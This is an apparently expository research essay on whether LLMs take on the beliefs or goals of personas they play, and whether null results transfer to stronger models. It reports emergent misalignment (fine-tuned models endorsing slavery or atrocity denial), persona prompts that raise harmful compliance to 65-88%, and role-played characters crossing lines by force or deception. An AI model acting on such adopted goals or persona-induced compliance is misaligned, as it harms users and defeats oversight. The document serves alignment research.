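# Whether null results on persona adoption in current language models transfer to more capable predictors

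## Predictors, personas and what it means to adopt one

A large language model is a neural network that developers first train only to assign a probability to every token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) that might come next in a text. The model is a conditional distribution, P(next token | text so far), and training lowers its prediction error over a vast body of mostly human writing. To generate text, a program draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the text and repeats. "Predictor" refers to the model only as a system that predicts tokens, apart from the characters its text portrays. A persona is one of those characters, real or fictional, whose speech and conduct the model can produce, such as Charles Darwin, a rogue computer from a film or a polite assistant.

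Several research groups have tested for persona adoption, in which a model that speaks as a persona also takes on the persona's beliefs, values or goals. In many of these tests, they found little or none. These null results come mostly from openly available models of up to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). They also mostly concern factual belief, and goals have hardly been tested. Whether the results transfer to more capable models that nobody has tested depends a good deal on what "adopt" and "more capable" mean.

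### Why a predictor models the people it imitates

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gives the example of a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are". Grammar and general knowledge are enough to guess the next word. If that word is "sentient", predicting the rest of the passage well requires estimating what else a person who thinks rutabagas are sentient is likely to believe. This holds even though the belief is false and rare, because the task is to continue this author's text.

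Andreas describes the writing of the training text as a chain: an author with certain beliefs and desires forms an intention to communicate something, and the intention leads to an utterance. Only the utterances reach the model. Still, the best forecast of the next words weighs each possible kind of author by how likely that author is to have written the passage so far:

P(next words | text so far) = Σ over authors of P(author | text so far) × P(next words | author, text so far)

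A network that predicts well has to approximate the result of this sum, though it need not compute the sum explicitly. Keeping track of the author is an efficient way to approximate it.

Andreas trained a small network on a toy encyclopedia of 10,000 articles, each containing ten statements and no author label. A third of the imaginary authors believed one set of statements, a third believed a different set, and a third believed both sets, including the contradictions between them. A linear classifier that read the network's internal state at the fifth token identified the author's type with 98% accuracy. This is probably close to the best possible accuracy. If each token is one statement and the two sets are equally large and do not overlap, one in sixteen of the authors who believe both sets will open with five statements from the same set by chance, which caps accuracy at roughly 98%.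 When Andreas set the internal state to its average value for articles by the first type of author, the network produced that type's statements 89% of the time. The network therefore both encoded the author's beliefs and used them to produce statements.

He adds that the network as a whole had no coherent view of the toy world, since its articles contradicted one another from one sample to the next. The beliefs belonged to the authors it was modelling. A representation of Darwin's beliefs somewhere inside a network is therefore no evidence of adoption, because any good predictor of Darwin needs one.

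### Role-play, post-training and the Assistant

A base model is a network trained only to predict text. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes two steps for turning one into a chatbot. A developer puts the model inside a program that alternates its text with the user's, and starts the conversation with a short preamble that describes a helpful agent and gives some sample dialogue. The most likely continuation is then whatever such an agent would reply.

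Shanahan and colleagues call this role-play, and much of the vocabulary of the present debate comes from their paper, which took part of it from a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus. In their terms, the base model and the sampling procedure together form a simulator, and the characters are simulacra. The simulator maintains a distribution over all the characters that fit the conversation so far, rather than choosing one at the start, and the distribution narrows as the conversation goes on. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which a user asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it, and then has it reveal the answer. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well, because it never chose one to begin with.

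Shanahan and colleagues conclude that the simulator has no beliefs, goals or agency of its own, and that a chatbot's threats or pleas do not expose a hidden self behind the role. They propose this as a way to describe base models and do not test it experimentally. They acknowledge that the distinction between simulator and simulacra may start to break down once developers apply reinforcement learning.

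Developers now nearly always train a language model further after text prediction. This further training, called post-training, includes fine-tuning on example dialogues and reinforcement learning, which makes highly scored responses more likely. It leads the model to answer users in the voice of one particular persona, the Assistant. The most developed account of how this works is the persona selection model, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of the AI company Anthropic set out in *The Persona Selection Model*. According to this account, a language model learns during text prediction to simulate many characters from its training text. Post-training then refines the model's version of one of them, the Assistant, and users mainly deal with this character.

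How completely the persona selection model explains the behaviour of AI systems is an open question, even for its proponents, but it does make sense of some odd findings. One is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples leads to broadly harmful behaviour. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it sometimes claimed, in conversations unrelated to coding, that humans belong in slavery. According to the persona selection model, the training examples are evidence about the Assistant's character, and a person who quietly plants security holes is more likely than most to be malicious in other ways.

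### Three levels of adoption

*Role-play* can mean anything from reciting lines to a lasting change in the actor, and studies of "persona adoption" measure quite different things. For example, *ANIMASK* (2026), a study of role-play in simulated story worlds, includes a character named Isolde Varne, who places her own supremacy above any moral restraint. A model asked to play her could adopt the persona at three levels.

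1. Speech: the model outputs what Varne would say. Any competent role-play gets this far.
2. Representation: the model's internal representation of the world shifts toward Varne's view. The network must encode "Varne thinks mercy is weakness" in any case, in order to predict her. The shift consists in encoding "mercy is weakness" in the way the network encodes statements it treats as true.
3. Goals: the model keeps Varne's aims outside the role and acts on them, in conversations where nobody asked for her.

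Speech alone is only voicing. Adoption proper begins with representation, and the null results typically concern models that voice the persona very well.

The goal level requires some notion of what it means for a model to have a goal. Marks and colleagues roughly count a system as an agent if it prefers some futures to others, works out what its actions would lead to, and acts to bring about the futures it prefers. They also report a result that suggests what a test at this level might look like. They wrote an unfinished user message that promised an easy probability problem if a coin came up heads and a request to plan the poisoning of a city's water supply if it came up tails. When Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the user's sentence, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many variants of the message, the underlying base model typically gave each outcome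 about even odds. The Assistant's preferences had thus affected text the model was writing as the user. This falls well short of demonstrating a goal because, as Marks and colleagues point out, the Assistant's traits may simply leak into everything the model generates, without anything in the model working toward an end.

For safety, the goal level matters most, but speech can also do harm. Shanahan and colleagues stress that a chatbot with access to email or a bank account can do real damage while playing a part, and that a user who has lost money will find little comfort in knowing it was only role-play. But such damage depends on a context that sets up the part, and developers can look for such contexts, block them, or end the role-play. A goal that outlasted the role would still operate while the model spoke as the ordinary Assistant, and a tester who examined only the role-play could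 easily miss it. Berger and Dung (2026), in *Mask or Mind?*, likewise hold that it matters for AI risk whether a model merely plays deceptive agents or is one. They also warn that the two are hard to tell apart, because role-play resembles the behaviour it imitates.

A result at one level of persona adoption does not settle what happens at the next. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) showed this experimentally for speech and representation. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, they prompted models to speak as historical figures, and the models did so fluently while their internal representation of what is true hardly changed.

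The gap between representation and goals is wider, since beliefs and aims need not change together. A swindler needs accurate beliefs about the world, and so would Varne. A model could keep all its modern factual beliefs and still take over a character's aims, and a test of those beliefs would not detect the change. Conversely, a model that came to represent Victorian physics as true would not thereby acquire a new aim.

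Even when a model is playing a role, how it describes the persona can differ from how it acts. In *ANIMASK*, characters could describe their personas accurately in interviews and then make the same decisions the model would have made without the persona. At one point, the persona of a character named Varne calls for a forceful act, but she chooses a more cautious one, as does the model without her persona. Across 546 pairings of characters with models, the rank correlation between how well a character's traits came through and how much the persona changed its decisions was between -0.22 and +0.09, which is close to no relation. The persona affected self-description more than conduct here, but the reverse could happen in other cases.

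Philosophers disagree about whether such characters have minds. In *What's it like to be a chat?*, Keeling and Street (2026) argue that they do, and that these minds arise between user and model, in reply to Jonathan Birch, who regards the characters as an illusion on the user's part. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, an online essay, recounts a related dispute about the Assistant. The philosopher David Chalmers maintains that Anthropic's Claude "realizes" the Assistant and does not merely play it, while Jack Lindsey asks what the model is then doing when it writes John F. Kennedy's lines in a transcript. Adoption can be studied without settling either dispute. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers uses the terms "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", which a system has if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something with beliefs and desires, whatever else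 is true of it. The three levels require nothing beyond these, since they concern outputs, internal activations and conduct across contexts, which even someone who thinks that no machine believes anything can measure.

### What "more capable" can mean

Capability is also several things, which tend to rise together but need not.

Prediction error is the most basic measure of a predictor's capability. It is the average of -log P(actual next token) over text the model has not seen, so it falls as the model gives the true continuation a higher probability. Adding parameters can reduce this error because a larger network has room for finer distinctions, including distinctions between characters, but size alone does not guarantee an improvement. The length of coherent output is how much text the model can write before it stops looking like the work of one author with one set of beliefs and aims.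 In 2022 this could be very short. Andreas quotes a sample from a GPT-3 model whose narrator says that he never ate grilled cheese before his mother died, and also that she always made it for him as a child. A character that becomes inconsistent within three sentences cannot pursue a goal, so increases in coherent length bear directly on the goal level.

More post-training, by contrast, changes which text the model produces and may add machinery that has little to do with prediction. Marks and colleagues expect that post-training on a much larger scale would give more opportunity for agency that belongs to no persona to develop. A model that becomes more capable this way may not be a better predictor, or may no longer be mainly a predictor.

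Comparisons between real models mix these axes. Sturgeon and colleagues ran their main experiments on Llama 3.3 70B and repeated key parts on Qwen 3 8B. The Llama model has almost nine times as many parameters, but the two also come from different companies and differ in training text and post-training, so a difference between them cannot be attributed to size alone. Both had also been post-trained, so the existing null results describe predictors trained to act as an Assistant, and are weaker evidence about base models than the word "predictor" might suggest.

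Suppose tests of a model found little or no adoption of a persona at some level, such as representation or goals. That null result transfers if it still holds at the same level when the same persona is induced in the same way in a model with lower prediction error, more parameters and longer coherent output, with post-training kept as similar as possible. There are measurements of representation to extrapolate from, but very few of goals, so a forecast about goals has to rely much more on argument.

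## What the null results found

Sturgeon and colleagues provide most of the evidence on whether a model comes to believe what it says in a role. They looked for claims on which a persona and a modern encyclopedia disagree. For example, Charles Darwin would have accepted that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, but physicists have since abandoned the idea. If a model starts to represent this claim as true while it speaks as Darwin, the persona has changed the model's internal representations as well as its output.

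Such a claim could also move toward "true" for reasons unrelated to Darwin. Talk of the nineteenth century might make a model more accepting of old-fashioned statements in general. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore compared two sets of 120 statements for each persona. Both sets cover similar topics and are false today, but the persona would probably have accepted the "era-believed" statements and would have rejected the "era-false" ones. If only the era-believed set moves toward "true", the persona's own opinions are the likely cause. Ten of the 15 personas were historical people, from Herodotus to Richard Nixon, and five were generic types, such as an Athenian chronicler and a Victorian spiritualist.

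### How the belief tests work

Sturgeon and colleagues used a truth probe to find out what a model represents as true. A truth probe is a simple classifier applied to a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. The researchers gave the model 800 true and 800 false statements from an existing dataset and recorded the activations at the last token of each. They then fitted a logistic regression, which finds the weighted sum of activations that best separates true statements from false ones. Applying the same weights to a new statement's activations produces a raw score for that statement.

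Raw scores are hard to compare across models because their zero point and spread vary. Sturgeon and colleagues rescaled them as follows:

calibrated score = (s − F) / (T − F)

Here s is the statement's raw score, F is the average raw score of statements known to be false, and T is the average for statements known to be true. The average false statement therefore scores 0 and the average true statement scores 1. If training raises a claim's score by 0.05, the claim has moved a twentieth of the way from the false average to the true average.

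Sturgeon and colleagues trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model because fine-tuning can alter which pattern of activations marks a statement as true. They kept the original probe when they used prompts, which leave the weights unchanged. They probed Llama 3.3 70B at layers 30 and 56, and Qwen 3 8B at layer 24. The results from Llama's layer 30 deserve less weight because the probe, trained on plain text, performed no better than chance at that layer on statements in chat format. At layer 56, it ranked a true chat-format statement above a false one 92% of the time.

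They also ran two behavioural tests. In the first, they put a claim believed in the persona's era into the model's previous turn, phrased as the persona would phrase it, and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A second model judged whether the tested model stood by the claim. In the second test, they asked a further question whose answer depends on the claim, to see whether the model would reason from it.

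### Fluent role-play with little change in belief

Sturgeon and colleagues induced the personas in three relatively light ways. They described the character in a prompt, filled the context with up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life that never named the character, or fine-tuned the model on 300 answers that Claude Sonnet 4 had written in character.

Two of these methods worked almost perfectly at making Llama speak as the persona. When asked for facts such as its name, birthplace and era, Llama answered as the persona 100% of the time with the prompt and 98.4% of the time after fine-tuning. On open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, a judge scored the fine-tuned model 86.8 out of 100 for staying in character, compared with 59.0 for the prompted model.

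Yet fine-tuning raised the scores of falsehoods believed in the persona's era by only 0.05 on Llama and 0.04 on Qwen, to +0.43 and +0.36, which implies starting scores of about +0.38 and +0.32. Statements that both the persona and a modern reader would accept scored +0.86 on Llama after fine-tuning. Many of the falsehoods were once respectable science, and the models seem to have assigned them fairly high plausibility even before fine-tuning on the Darwin persona.

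The behavioural results agree. Fine-tuned Llama defended era-believed claims 14.2% of the time and reasoned from them 34.5% of the time, and the rates for Qwen were 17.3% and 26.4%. Llama also defended 64.9% of the true statements its persona would have accepted, so its low defence rate for era-believed claims was not a result of giving way to every challenge. It often took back a false claim while staying in character, so that "Darwin" conceded the point in Darwin's voice. The rates varied considerably between personas, and the standard deviation of Llama's defence rate was about 11 percentage points.

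Probe scores also correlate weakly (0.21) with whether fine-tuned models defend individual statements. The models defended about 7% of statements whose probe score was one standard deviation below average and 27% of those one standard deviation above. This is some reason to think that the probe detects something that affects behaviour, even if that is closer to plausibility than to belief.

These effects are small but not zero. On Llama, a persona prompt lowered the raw probe scores of every kind of statement, including true ones, but for all 15 personas it lowered the era-believed falsehoods less than their matched controls. The difference was +0.86 for prompting and +0.93 for fine-tuning at layer 56. These figures are in raw units, not fractions of the distance from false to true, so they can't be compared directly with the +0.05. On a calibrated scale, the difference for fine-tuning was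 +0.08 on Llama (at the less reliable layer 30) and +0.03 on Qwen.

Some of this trace may have little to do with the particular character. When Sturgeon and colleagues filled Llama's context with facts from the lives of the other personas, they still found a raw difference of +0.67, compared with +0.88 for facts about the right person. Neutral encyclopedia material produced about +0.35. On Qwen, only facts about the right person had a positive effect. (The Llama figures again come from layer 30.)

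The null result for in-context examples is also the weakest of the three, because the model often failed to adopt the persona. Even with 32 examples, Llama identified as the character only 50.4% of the time. It identified as some famous figures in 80 to 100% of answers, but never as some obscure ones. It is unsurprising that the model's beliefs did not shift when it did not even speak as the persona.

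Sturgeon and colleagues trained a second probe to separate era-believed from era-false statements, and it was right 95.2% of the time. Its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth probe's, with a cosine similarity of -0.003 (identical directions have a cosine of 1). Llama thus encodes whether a persona would agree with a claim separately from whether the claim is true. This fits the previous section's account of prediction, in which a good predictor of Darwin must keep track of what Darwin believes.

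### Character training moves belief further

The null result weakens when developers train a character more thoroughly. Sturgeon and colleagues used Open Character Training, which starts from a short "constitution" describing the persona's voice and worldview. They had DeepSeek V4 write replies that follow the constitution, trained the target model to prefer those replies to its own out-of-character ones, and then trained it on introspective passages written as the character. Light fine-tuning only gives a model examples to copy, whereas this method also trains it to avoid its usual answers and to describe itself as someone else.

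After this training, Llama defended claims believed in the persona's era 62.3% of the time and reasoned from them 70.1% of the time. For Qwen, the rates were 41.6% and 53.8%. Llama also defended 13.5% of claims its persona would have rejected, up from 0.5% after light fine-tuning, but it defended the persona's actual errors far more often.

Character training also moved the probe scores, by +0.124 on Llama at layer 30, +0.201 at Llama's more reliable layer 56, and +0.089 on Qwen. These figures measure how much further the era-believed statements moved than their controls, whereas the +0.05 and +0.04 for light fine-tuning measure the movement of the era-believed statements alone. Measured relative to controls, light fine-tuning gives -0.029 on Llama at layer 56 and +0.047 on Qwen, so the contrast between the two kinds of training is clear on Llama.

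Sturgeon and colleagues are inconsistent about Qwen. They write in a figure caption that the shift from character training appeared only on Llama, but they report a shift of +0.089 on Qwen in the main text. The appendix supports the main text: the shift was positive for all 15 personas with retrained probes, and a smaller shift of +0.050 remained with the original model's probe, positive for 14 of them. So character training did move Qwen's representations, but it is less clear that it moved them more than light fine-tuning did, because the order depends on the probe. Character training produced the larger shift with retrained probes (+0.089, against +0.047 for light fine-tuning), while light fine-tuning produced the larger shift with the original probe (+0.089, against +0.050 for character training).

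Llama's result also depends on how the probe's scale is calibrated. With the original calibration, the original probe gives only +0.04 at layer 56. When Sturgeon and colleagues kept the probe's direction but reset 0 and 1 using the trained model's responses to known true and false statements, the figure rose to +0.39. They also removed from the activations the direction that separates era-believed from era-false statements, in case the retrained probe had learned to recognise period topics. Llama kept 61% of the shift and Qwen kept 78%. A real change in what Llama treats as true seems the best explanation, though its size is uncertain.

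Fully adopting a persona's worldview also means rejecting what the persona would reject. A doctor from the 1840s, for example, would doubt germ theory as well as blame disease on bad air. None of the light methods lowered the scores of modern truths that the persona's era rejected, relative to truths the era accepted. Character training did so on Llama, with a shift of +0.146 at layer 56, and the trained model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. On Qwen the shift was only +0.036, and it appeared in 10 of the 15 personas.

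### Emergent misalignment as a comparison

Sturgeon and colleagues also tested models with emergent misalignment, which they had produced mainly by fine-tuning on bad medical advice, without assigning the models a character. These models matter here partly because the same probes registered a larger shift in them, which makes it less likely that the shifts under role-play looked small only because the probes were insensitive.

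The largest change was in false statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible for them. These two categories rose by an average of 0.28 on Llama and 0.15 on Qwen 3 8B, even though the training data was about medicine.

| Training | Shift toward "true", Llama 70B | Shift toward "true", Qwen 8B | Defended, Llama | Defended, Qwen | Reasoned from, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
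| Light persona fine-tuning | +0.05 | +0.04 | 14.2% | 17.3% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.124 | +0.089 | 62.3% | 41.6% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | +0.15 | 56% | 43% | 82% |

The shifts for character training are differences from matched controls, as explained above, and those in the other two rows are direct movements.

The comparison somewhat overstates the effect of emergent misalignment. Sturgeon and colleagues tested thirteen categories of statement, and the +0.28 and +0.15 come from the two categories that rose most. Averaged over all thirteen, several of which are harmless controls, the shift is only about +0.11 on Llama and +0.04 on Qwen. The misaligned models also defended false statements at high rates in every category, including geography, where probe scores hardly moved. This general stubbornness is different from a new belief, and it probably accounts for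 part of the 56%.

The amount of training could also explain the gap between persona fine-tuning and emergent misalignment. To check this, Sturgeon and colleagues trained models on answers in the character of Ada Lovelace, using the same recipe and number of examples as for the misaligned models. With 7,049 examples, the Lovelace training shifted Llama's era-believed falsehoods by +0.17, compared with +0.44 for emergent misalignment in the same comparison. The Lovelace model defended its claims 3.3% of the time and the misaligned model 45.8%, so the kind of training matters. But the Lovelace shift had been -0.03 with 4,000 examples, so it is unclear whether the null result for light fine-tuning on Llama would hold with much more training. The test covered only one persona, and Qwen showed no such rise.

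### How much of the Assistant survives a role

Three other studies tested whether a persona determines how a model identifies itself and what it chooses to do, rather than what it believes. Each compared models in a role with the same models' default behaviour and found the default hard to remove completely.

One sign is that models sometimes still identify as language models in the middle of a role. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer the same questions in 275 roles and as its normal self, the Assistant, and averaged the activations for each. Subtracting the average for the roles from the average for the Assistant gave them a direction, the Assistant Axis, along which a model's activations move as it becomes more or less Assistant-like. They could then steer a model by adding a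 multiple of this direction to its activations while it wrote.

Without steering, a Qwen model told to be a debugger still gave its name as Qwen and said it was a large language model. It claimed to be Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years' experience, when steered away from the Assistant. When it was told to be an economist and asked where it came from, it named its actual developer, but after steering it said it was born in São Paulo. All three models took on new identities more often when steered, though Gemma mostly invented nonhuman ones.

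But Lu and colleagues chose the 50 roles for this test because models tended to keep their AI identity in them. The roles are jobs an Assistant could plausibly do, such as researcher or lawyer. When the same Llama model was given a detailed description of a historical figure in the Sturgeon experiments, it gave the persona's identity every time. Whether a model says it is an AI therefore depends heavily on the role, and the test measures only what the model says.

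The Assistant persona can also have only a weak influence on a model's behavior. Lu and colleagues used prompts that assigned the models personas likely to comply with harmful requests. Depending on the model, the rate of harmful answers was 0.5% to 4.5% without these prompts and 65.3% to 88.5% with them. When the researchers kept the models' activations from moving too far from the Assistant end of the axis, the rate fell by nearly 60% with little or no loss of ability. They conclude that post-training ties a model only loosely to the Assistant.

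Over a long conversation, the default tends to return without any intervention. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) assigned eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, to seven models. The size of Gemini 2.5 Flash is undisclosed, and the other models had between 4 and 49 billion parameters. Each conversation ran for more than 100 rounds, in which the user either interviewed the character or asked for ordinary things such as recipes and travel plans. At ten points in each conversation, the researchers inserted test questions to measure personality, knowledge of the character and willingness to answer harmful requests.

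The models kept to their assigned characters less as the conversations went on, even though the persona's description stayed in the prompt throughout. The decline was faster when the user wanted practical help. Scores on personality questionnaires moved away from the character's known traits and toward those of the same model with no persona. The number of word patterns that distinguished persona answers from ordinary ones fell by 41.27% between the first and last rounds. Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, at first answered a question about how to kill someone painfully with some relish, but refused after 102 rounds of interview. The decline was smaller in larger models but remained significant even in the largest.

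One would expect this behaviour if the context sustains a prompted persona and the model does not adopt it as its own. But it is weak evidence about adoption, because Luz de Araujo and colleagues measured only outputs. A lasting change would require training, and all their personas came from prompts, which leave the weights unchanged and have no effect after the conversation ends.

*ANIMASK* examined individual choices and found that the default also limits a character from the beginning. The researchers took 40 stories that the models could not have memorised, half of them English short stories and half Chinese drama scripts. They stopped each story somewhat past the middle and had six models play the characters from there. The models, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, are much more recent than those in the other studies. At each of 3,846 decisions, the researchers reran the choice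 with the persona removed, leaving only the character's name, location and factual memories. A judge model placed each action on a five-step scale: giving way, holding back, pressing, openly opposing, or crossing a line by means such as force or deception.

The main analysis covers the 2,824 decisions by characters who had passed interviews about their persona. Their actions fitted the persona 80 to 86% of the time, but the model without the persona would have chosen a fitting action about 75% of the time. The persona visibly changed the kind of action, in the direction it called for, in only 7 to 18% of decisions. These percentages are lower bounds, because removing the persona at one decision does not undo its influence on the story up to that point, and that influence may shape even the choice made without it.

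Where the default and the persona disagreed, the default was usually more cautious, and most of the stories stalled as a result. In one script, a secretary receives an offer that would save her cousin. The author had her accept, but under all six models she neither accepts nor refuses before the story stops. Only seven of the 240 replays ended with a goal achieved, whereas 39 of the 40 authors resolved the central conflict. Other language models ran the story world and decided the consequences of each action, so they may have contributed to the stalling.

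The limit on the characters is only partial. When a persona called for crossing a line, the character crossed it 80% of the time, and the model's default behavior prevented it in the other 20%. Without the persona, the model crossed the line in 66% of the same situations, perhaps because the story had already led up to it. The persona therefore added 14 percentage points.

### From beliefs to goals

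None of the four studies tested whether a model takes on a persona's goals and keeps them outside the role, and the belief tests cannot easily be adapted to do so. Calibrating a truth probe requires statements known to be true and others known to be false. A goal such as Machiavelli's "Florence must expel the foreign armies" is neither true nor false in the way that a claim about the aether is, and researchers have no comparable list of goals that a given model is known to have or lack.

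The closest test in the Sturgeon study is one of the thirteen categories in its emergent misalignment tests. It contains statements that the researchers counted as false, such as that an AI system should eliminate humans to free up resources. The misaligned models moved inconsistently on these statements: +0.12 for Llama, +0.03 for Qwen 2.5 14B and -0.10 for Qwen 3 8B. Even a large, consistent rise would have shown only that a model had come to approve of a statement, not that it would act on it.

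*ANIMASK* comes closer to testing goals in another way, since its characters have explicit aims and face choices that affect them. But the models made every choice while playing a character. A model that fails to pursue a character's aims even when told to is unlikely to pursue them unprompted, which is mildly reassuring. However, the study used only prompted personas and leaves open whether fine-tuning a persona into the weights would loosen the limits it found.

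The belief study leaves a second gap for fine-tuned personas, where a goal could persist after the model stops playing the role. Sturgeon and colleagues kept the persona's description in the prompt when they evaluated the fine-tuned and character-trained models. Their main results therefore describe a model that was trained to be Darwin and was also prompted to play him. They do not settle what the same model would believe when it answered as the ordinary Assistant, and they show even less about what it would try to do.

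The choice of characters adds to the difficulty, because Marie Curie and Herodotus had few aims that would conflict with helping a user. A model could adopt all of their aims without anyone noticing. Sturgeon and colleagues also prepared personas whose aims would stand out more, including HAL 9000 and the wizard Saruman, but they left these out of their headline results and measured only what the models represented as true. Researchers could test goals directly by training one model as Machiavelli and another as Curie with the same method, removing every mention of either character, and giving both models long tasks in which gaining influence would go against the user's interests.

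## The case that a stronger predictor stays separate from its characters

Until someone runs a test of that kind, forecasts about goals in stronger models have to rest mostly on what prediction requires of a network. Several writers think a network that predicts many characters well must keep them separate from one another and from its own workings, and must do so more precisely as its predictions improve. If they are right, the null results should transfer to better predictors, at least for personas that come from a prompt.

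### The actress in the bar

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this case with a thought experiment in *Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?*, an essay in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An excellent actress has to learn to predict each individual drunk in a bar. She may develop parts of her brain that are good at acting drunk, but nobody would expect her to become drunk.

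Suppose someone keeps adjusting her brain to improve her predictions, much as training adjusts a network's parameters. If an adjustment made her drunk, she would think less carefully and might confuse drunk Alice with drunk Carol. Her predictions would get worse, so the person adjusting her brain would learn to avoid that change. Similarly, a network whose processing came to resemble a drug trip might predict that an English speaker will switch to Chinese.

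One objection is that people predict each other by partly becoming each other. To guess what Alice will do when she is angry, a friend may let himself feel some anger and see where it leads. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this about humans, but point out that it works because human brains share a basic structure, so one brain can serve as a template for another. A network has no such template at the start of training and must learn about many different people from scratch. They add that good reasoning about an uncertain event usually keeps several possibilities open instead of running a single simulation forward. Even where simulation is the best method, the predictor seldom becomes what it predicts.

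Yudkowsky made a related argument in 2023, that language models are predictors and not imitators. Suppose a web page lists large numbers, each followed by the two primes that multiply to give it. The author only had to multiply, but a network that reads the product first has to factor it to predict the primes, which is far harder. Similarly, predicting exactly which mistake a person will make takes a good deal of insight, though making the mistake takes none. A forecaster who played that person on stage would reproduce the mistakes without being prone to them herself. Yudkowsky concludes that predicting human text is a different and harder task than being a human, and that it would be surprising if networks solved it by thinking as humans do.

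This argument applies more to perfect prediction than to any actual network. The difficulty of scoring perfectly doesn't show how a network with limited computation will score well. No language model factors very large numbers internally, so it predicts those digits badly. The way to predict someone's systematic mistakes with the least computation may well be to run something like the reasoning that produces them. Models also solve many problems better when they write out steps as a person would, which suggests that some of their ability lies in the imitated reasoning.

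Drunkenness is also a convenient example because it impairs the actress, which a character's goal might not do. An actress who spends years playing an anti-whaling campaigner might come to care about whales and still act just as well. For the argument to cover goals, there must be a reason why holding a character's goal would worsen a network's predictions.

### Two speakers with opposed goals

Text with more than one character supplies such a reason. Suppose that in the minutes of a council meeting, Ann wants to sell a playing field and speaks for the sale in 95% of her turns, while Ben wants to keep the field and speaks for the sale in 5% of his. A predictor that tracks who is speaking will predict support for the sale with those same probabilities. If it held Ann's goal, and that goal affected everything it wrote, it would assign Ben a probability above 5%.

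The cost of this mistake is easy to calculate. If Ben supports the sale with probability p and the predictor assigns probability q, the extra loss on each of Ben's turns, in bits, is

p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The extra loss is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. With p at 5%, it works out as follows.

| Predicted chance that Ben supports the sale | Average loss per turn (bits) | Extra loss (bits) |
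|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.29 | 0 |
| 6% | 0.29 | 0.001 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 95% | 4.11 | 3.82 |

Holding Ben's goal would make the predictor just as inaccurate on Ann's turns. The same is true after a character leaves the scene. Villains in stories often lose, so a predictor that kept the villain's goal after his speech ended would mispredict the next chapter. Training on text therefore rewards a network for adopting a character when that character starts speaking or acting and dropping it when the text moves on.

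Some experimental evidence supports the idea that networks learn to keep characters apart. *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) studies pairs of simple automata with a few hidden states, each taking the other's output as its input. It proves that an observer who starts with independent estimates of the two automata's states can keep those estimates separate after every token, however long the exchange.

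Ehrlich and colleagues then trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the combined sequence. A linear readout of the final layer recovered the ideal estimate for each agent more accurately as training went on, and almost perfectly by step 50,000 (R² of at least 0.992). They also replaced the network's estimate for one agent with one from a different sequence. The predictions moved about 98% of the way to what the new estimate implied, so the network was using these estimates to make its predictions. The swap worked less well for some of the processes they tried.

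In a version where several agents passed messages through a central hub, tracking five agents separately also takes far fewer dimensions than a general joint representation (40 rather than 59,048). With three to five agents, the networks used almost exactly as many dimensions as separate tracking needs, by the researchers' measure.

However, these agents were automata without goals, and the networks were tiny compared with language models. The result shows that a network can keep its models of two agents separate, which the accuracy argument requires. It does not rule out that another part of a network favors one agent. The separation also depends on the network's input. In a further experiment, Ehrlich and colleagues hid one agent's actions. This entangled the two estimates, so an ideal observer needed about 22 dimensions instead of 8, and the trained networks also used more. Much real text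 has similar gaps, such as a letter whose reply is lost. The closest evidence from a full-sized language model is Sturgeon and colleagues' finding that Llama encodes whether a persona would accept a claim separately from whether the claim is true.

The council example also has a gap, because prediction error penalises a goal only if the goal makes predictions worse. A playwright with strong political views can write excellent lines for the other side. Similarly, a network that favoured Ann but predicted Ben perfectly would not be penalised for favouring her. Training on text prediction doesn't encourage a goal that has no effect on predictions, but it also doesn't remove one that arose for some other reason.

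### The operating system view

The accuracy argument concerns the goals of characters. Shanahan and colleagues made the further claim, about base models, that the predictor has no goals at all. Marks and colleagues call this the operating system view and present it as one of several possibilities, without endorsing it. On this view, the network is like a neutral simulation engine, which no more puppets the Assistant than the laws of physics puppet human beings.

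Scott Alexander defends much the same position on his blog Astral Codex Ten, in a post about the Janus essay that introduced the simulator vocabulary. He argues that a person who had to predict the text of a manuscript as accurately as possible might phone the librarian at Oxford and ask what it says. A GPT model from OpenAI never tries this, though it could probably explain how to make the call. Alexander expects the same of its successors, and writes that GPT will not become an agent "no matter how good it gets at this".

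The way developers train base models gives some support to this forecast. The network learns to predict passages that are already written, and its output can't change the text that follows, so training never rewards a plan to make the text easier to predict. This is as true for a stronger predictor trained this way as for a weaker one.

After post-training, the view comes in two forms. In its strict form, the model is still purely a predictor, and fine-tuning has only changed which character it expects to find in the Assistant's place. The training examples act as evidence, roughly according to Bayes' rule:

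P(character | examples) ∝ P(examples | character) × P(character)

The relaxed form allows small additions to the engine, such as a filter that blocks sexual content, as long as they add no new agency. Marks and colleagues give a reason to expect something like this. Post-training mostly targets behaviour that a helpful, knowledgeable person could produce, and the network can already simulate such people. Adapting that ability is simpler than building a new agent, just as evolution adapted one set of forelimb bones to many uses.

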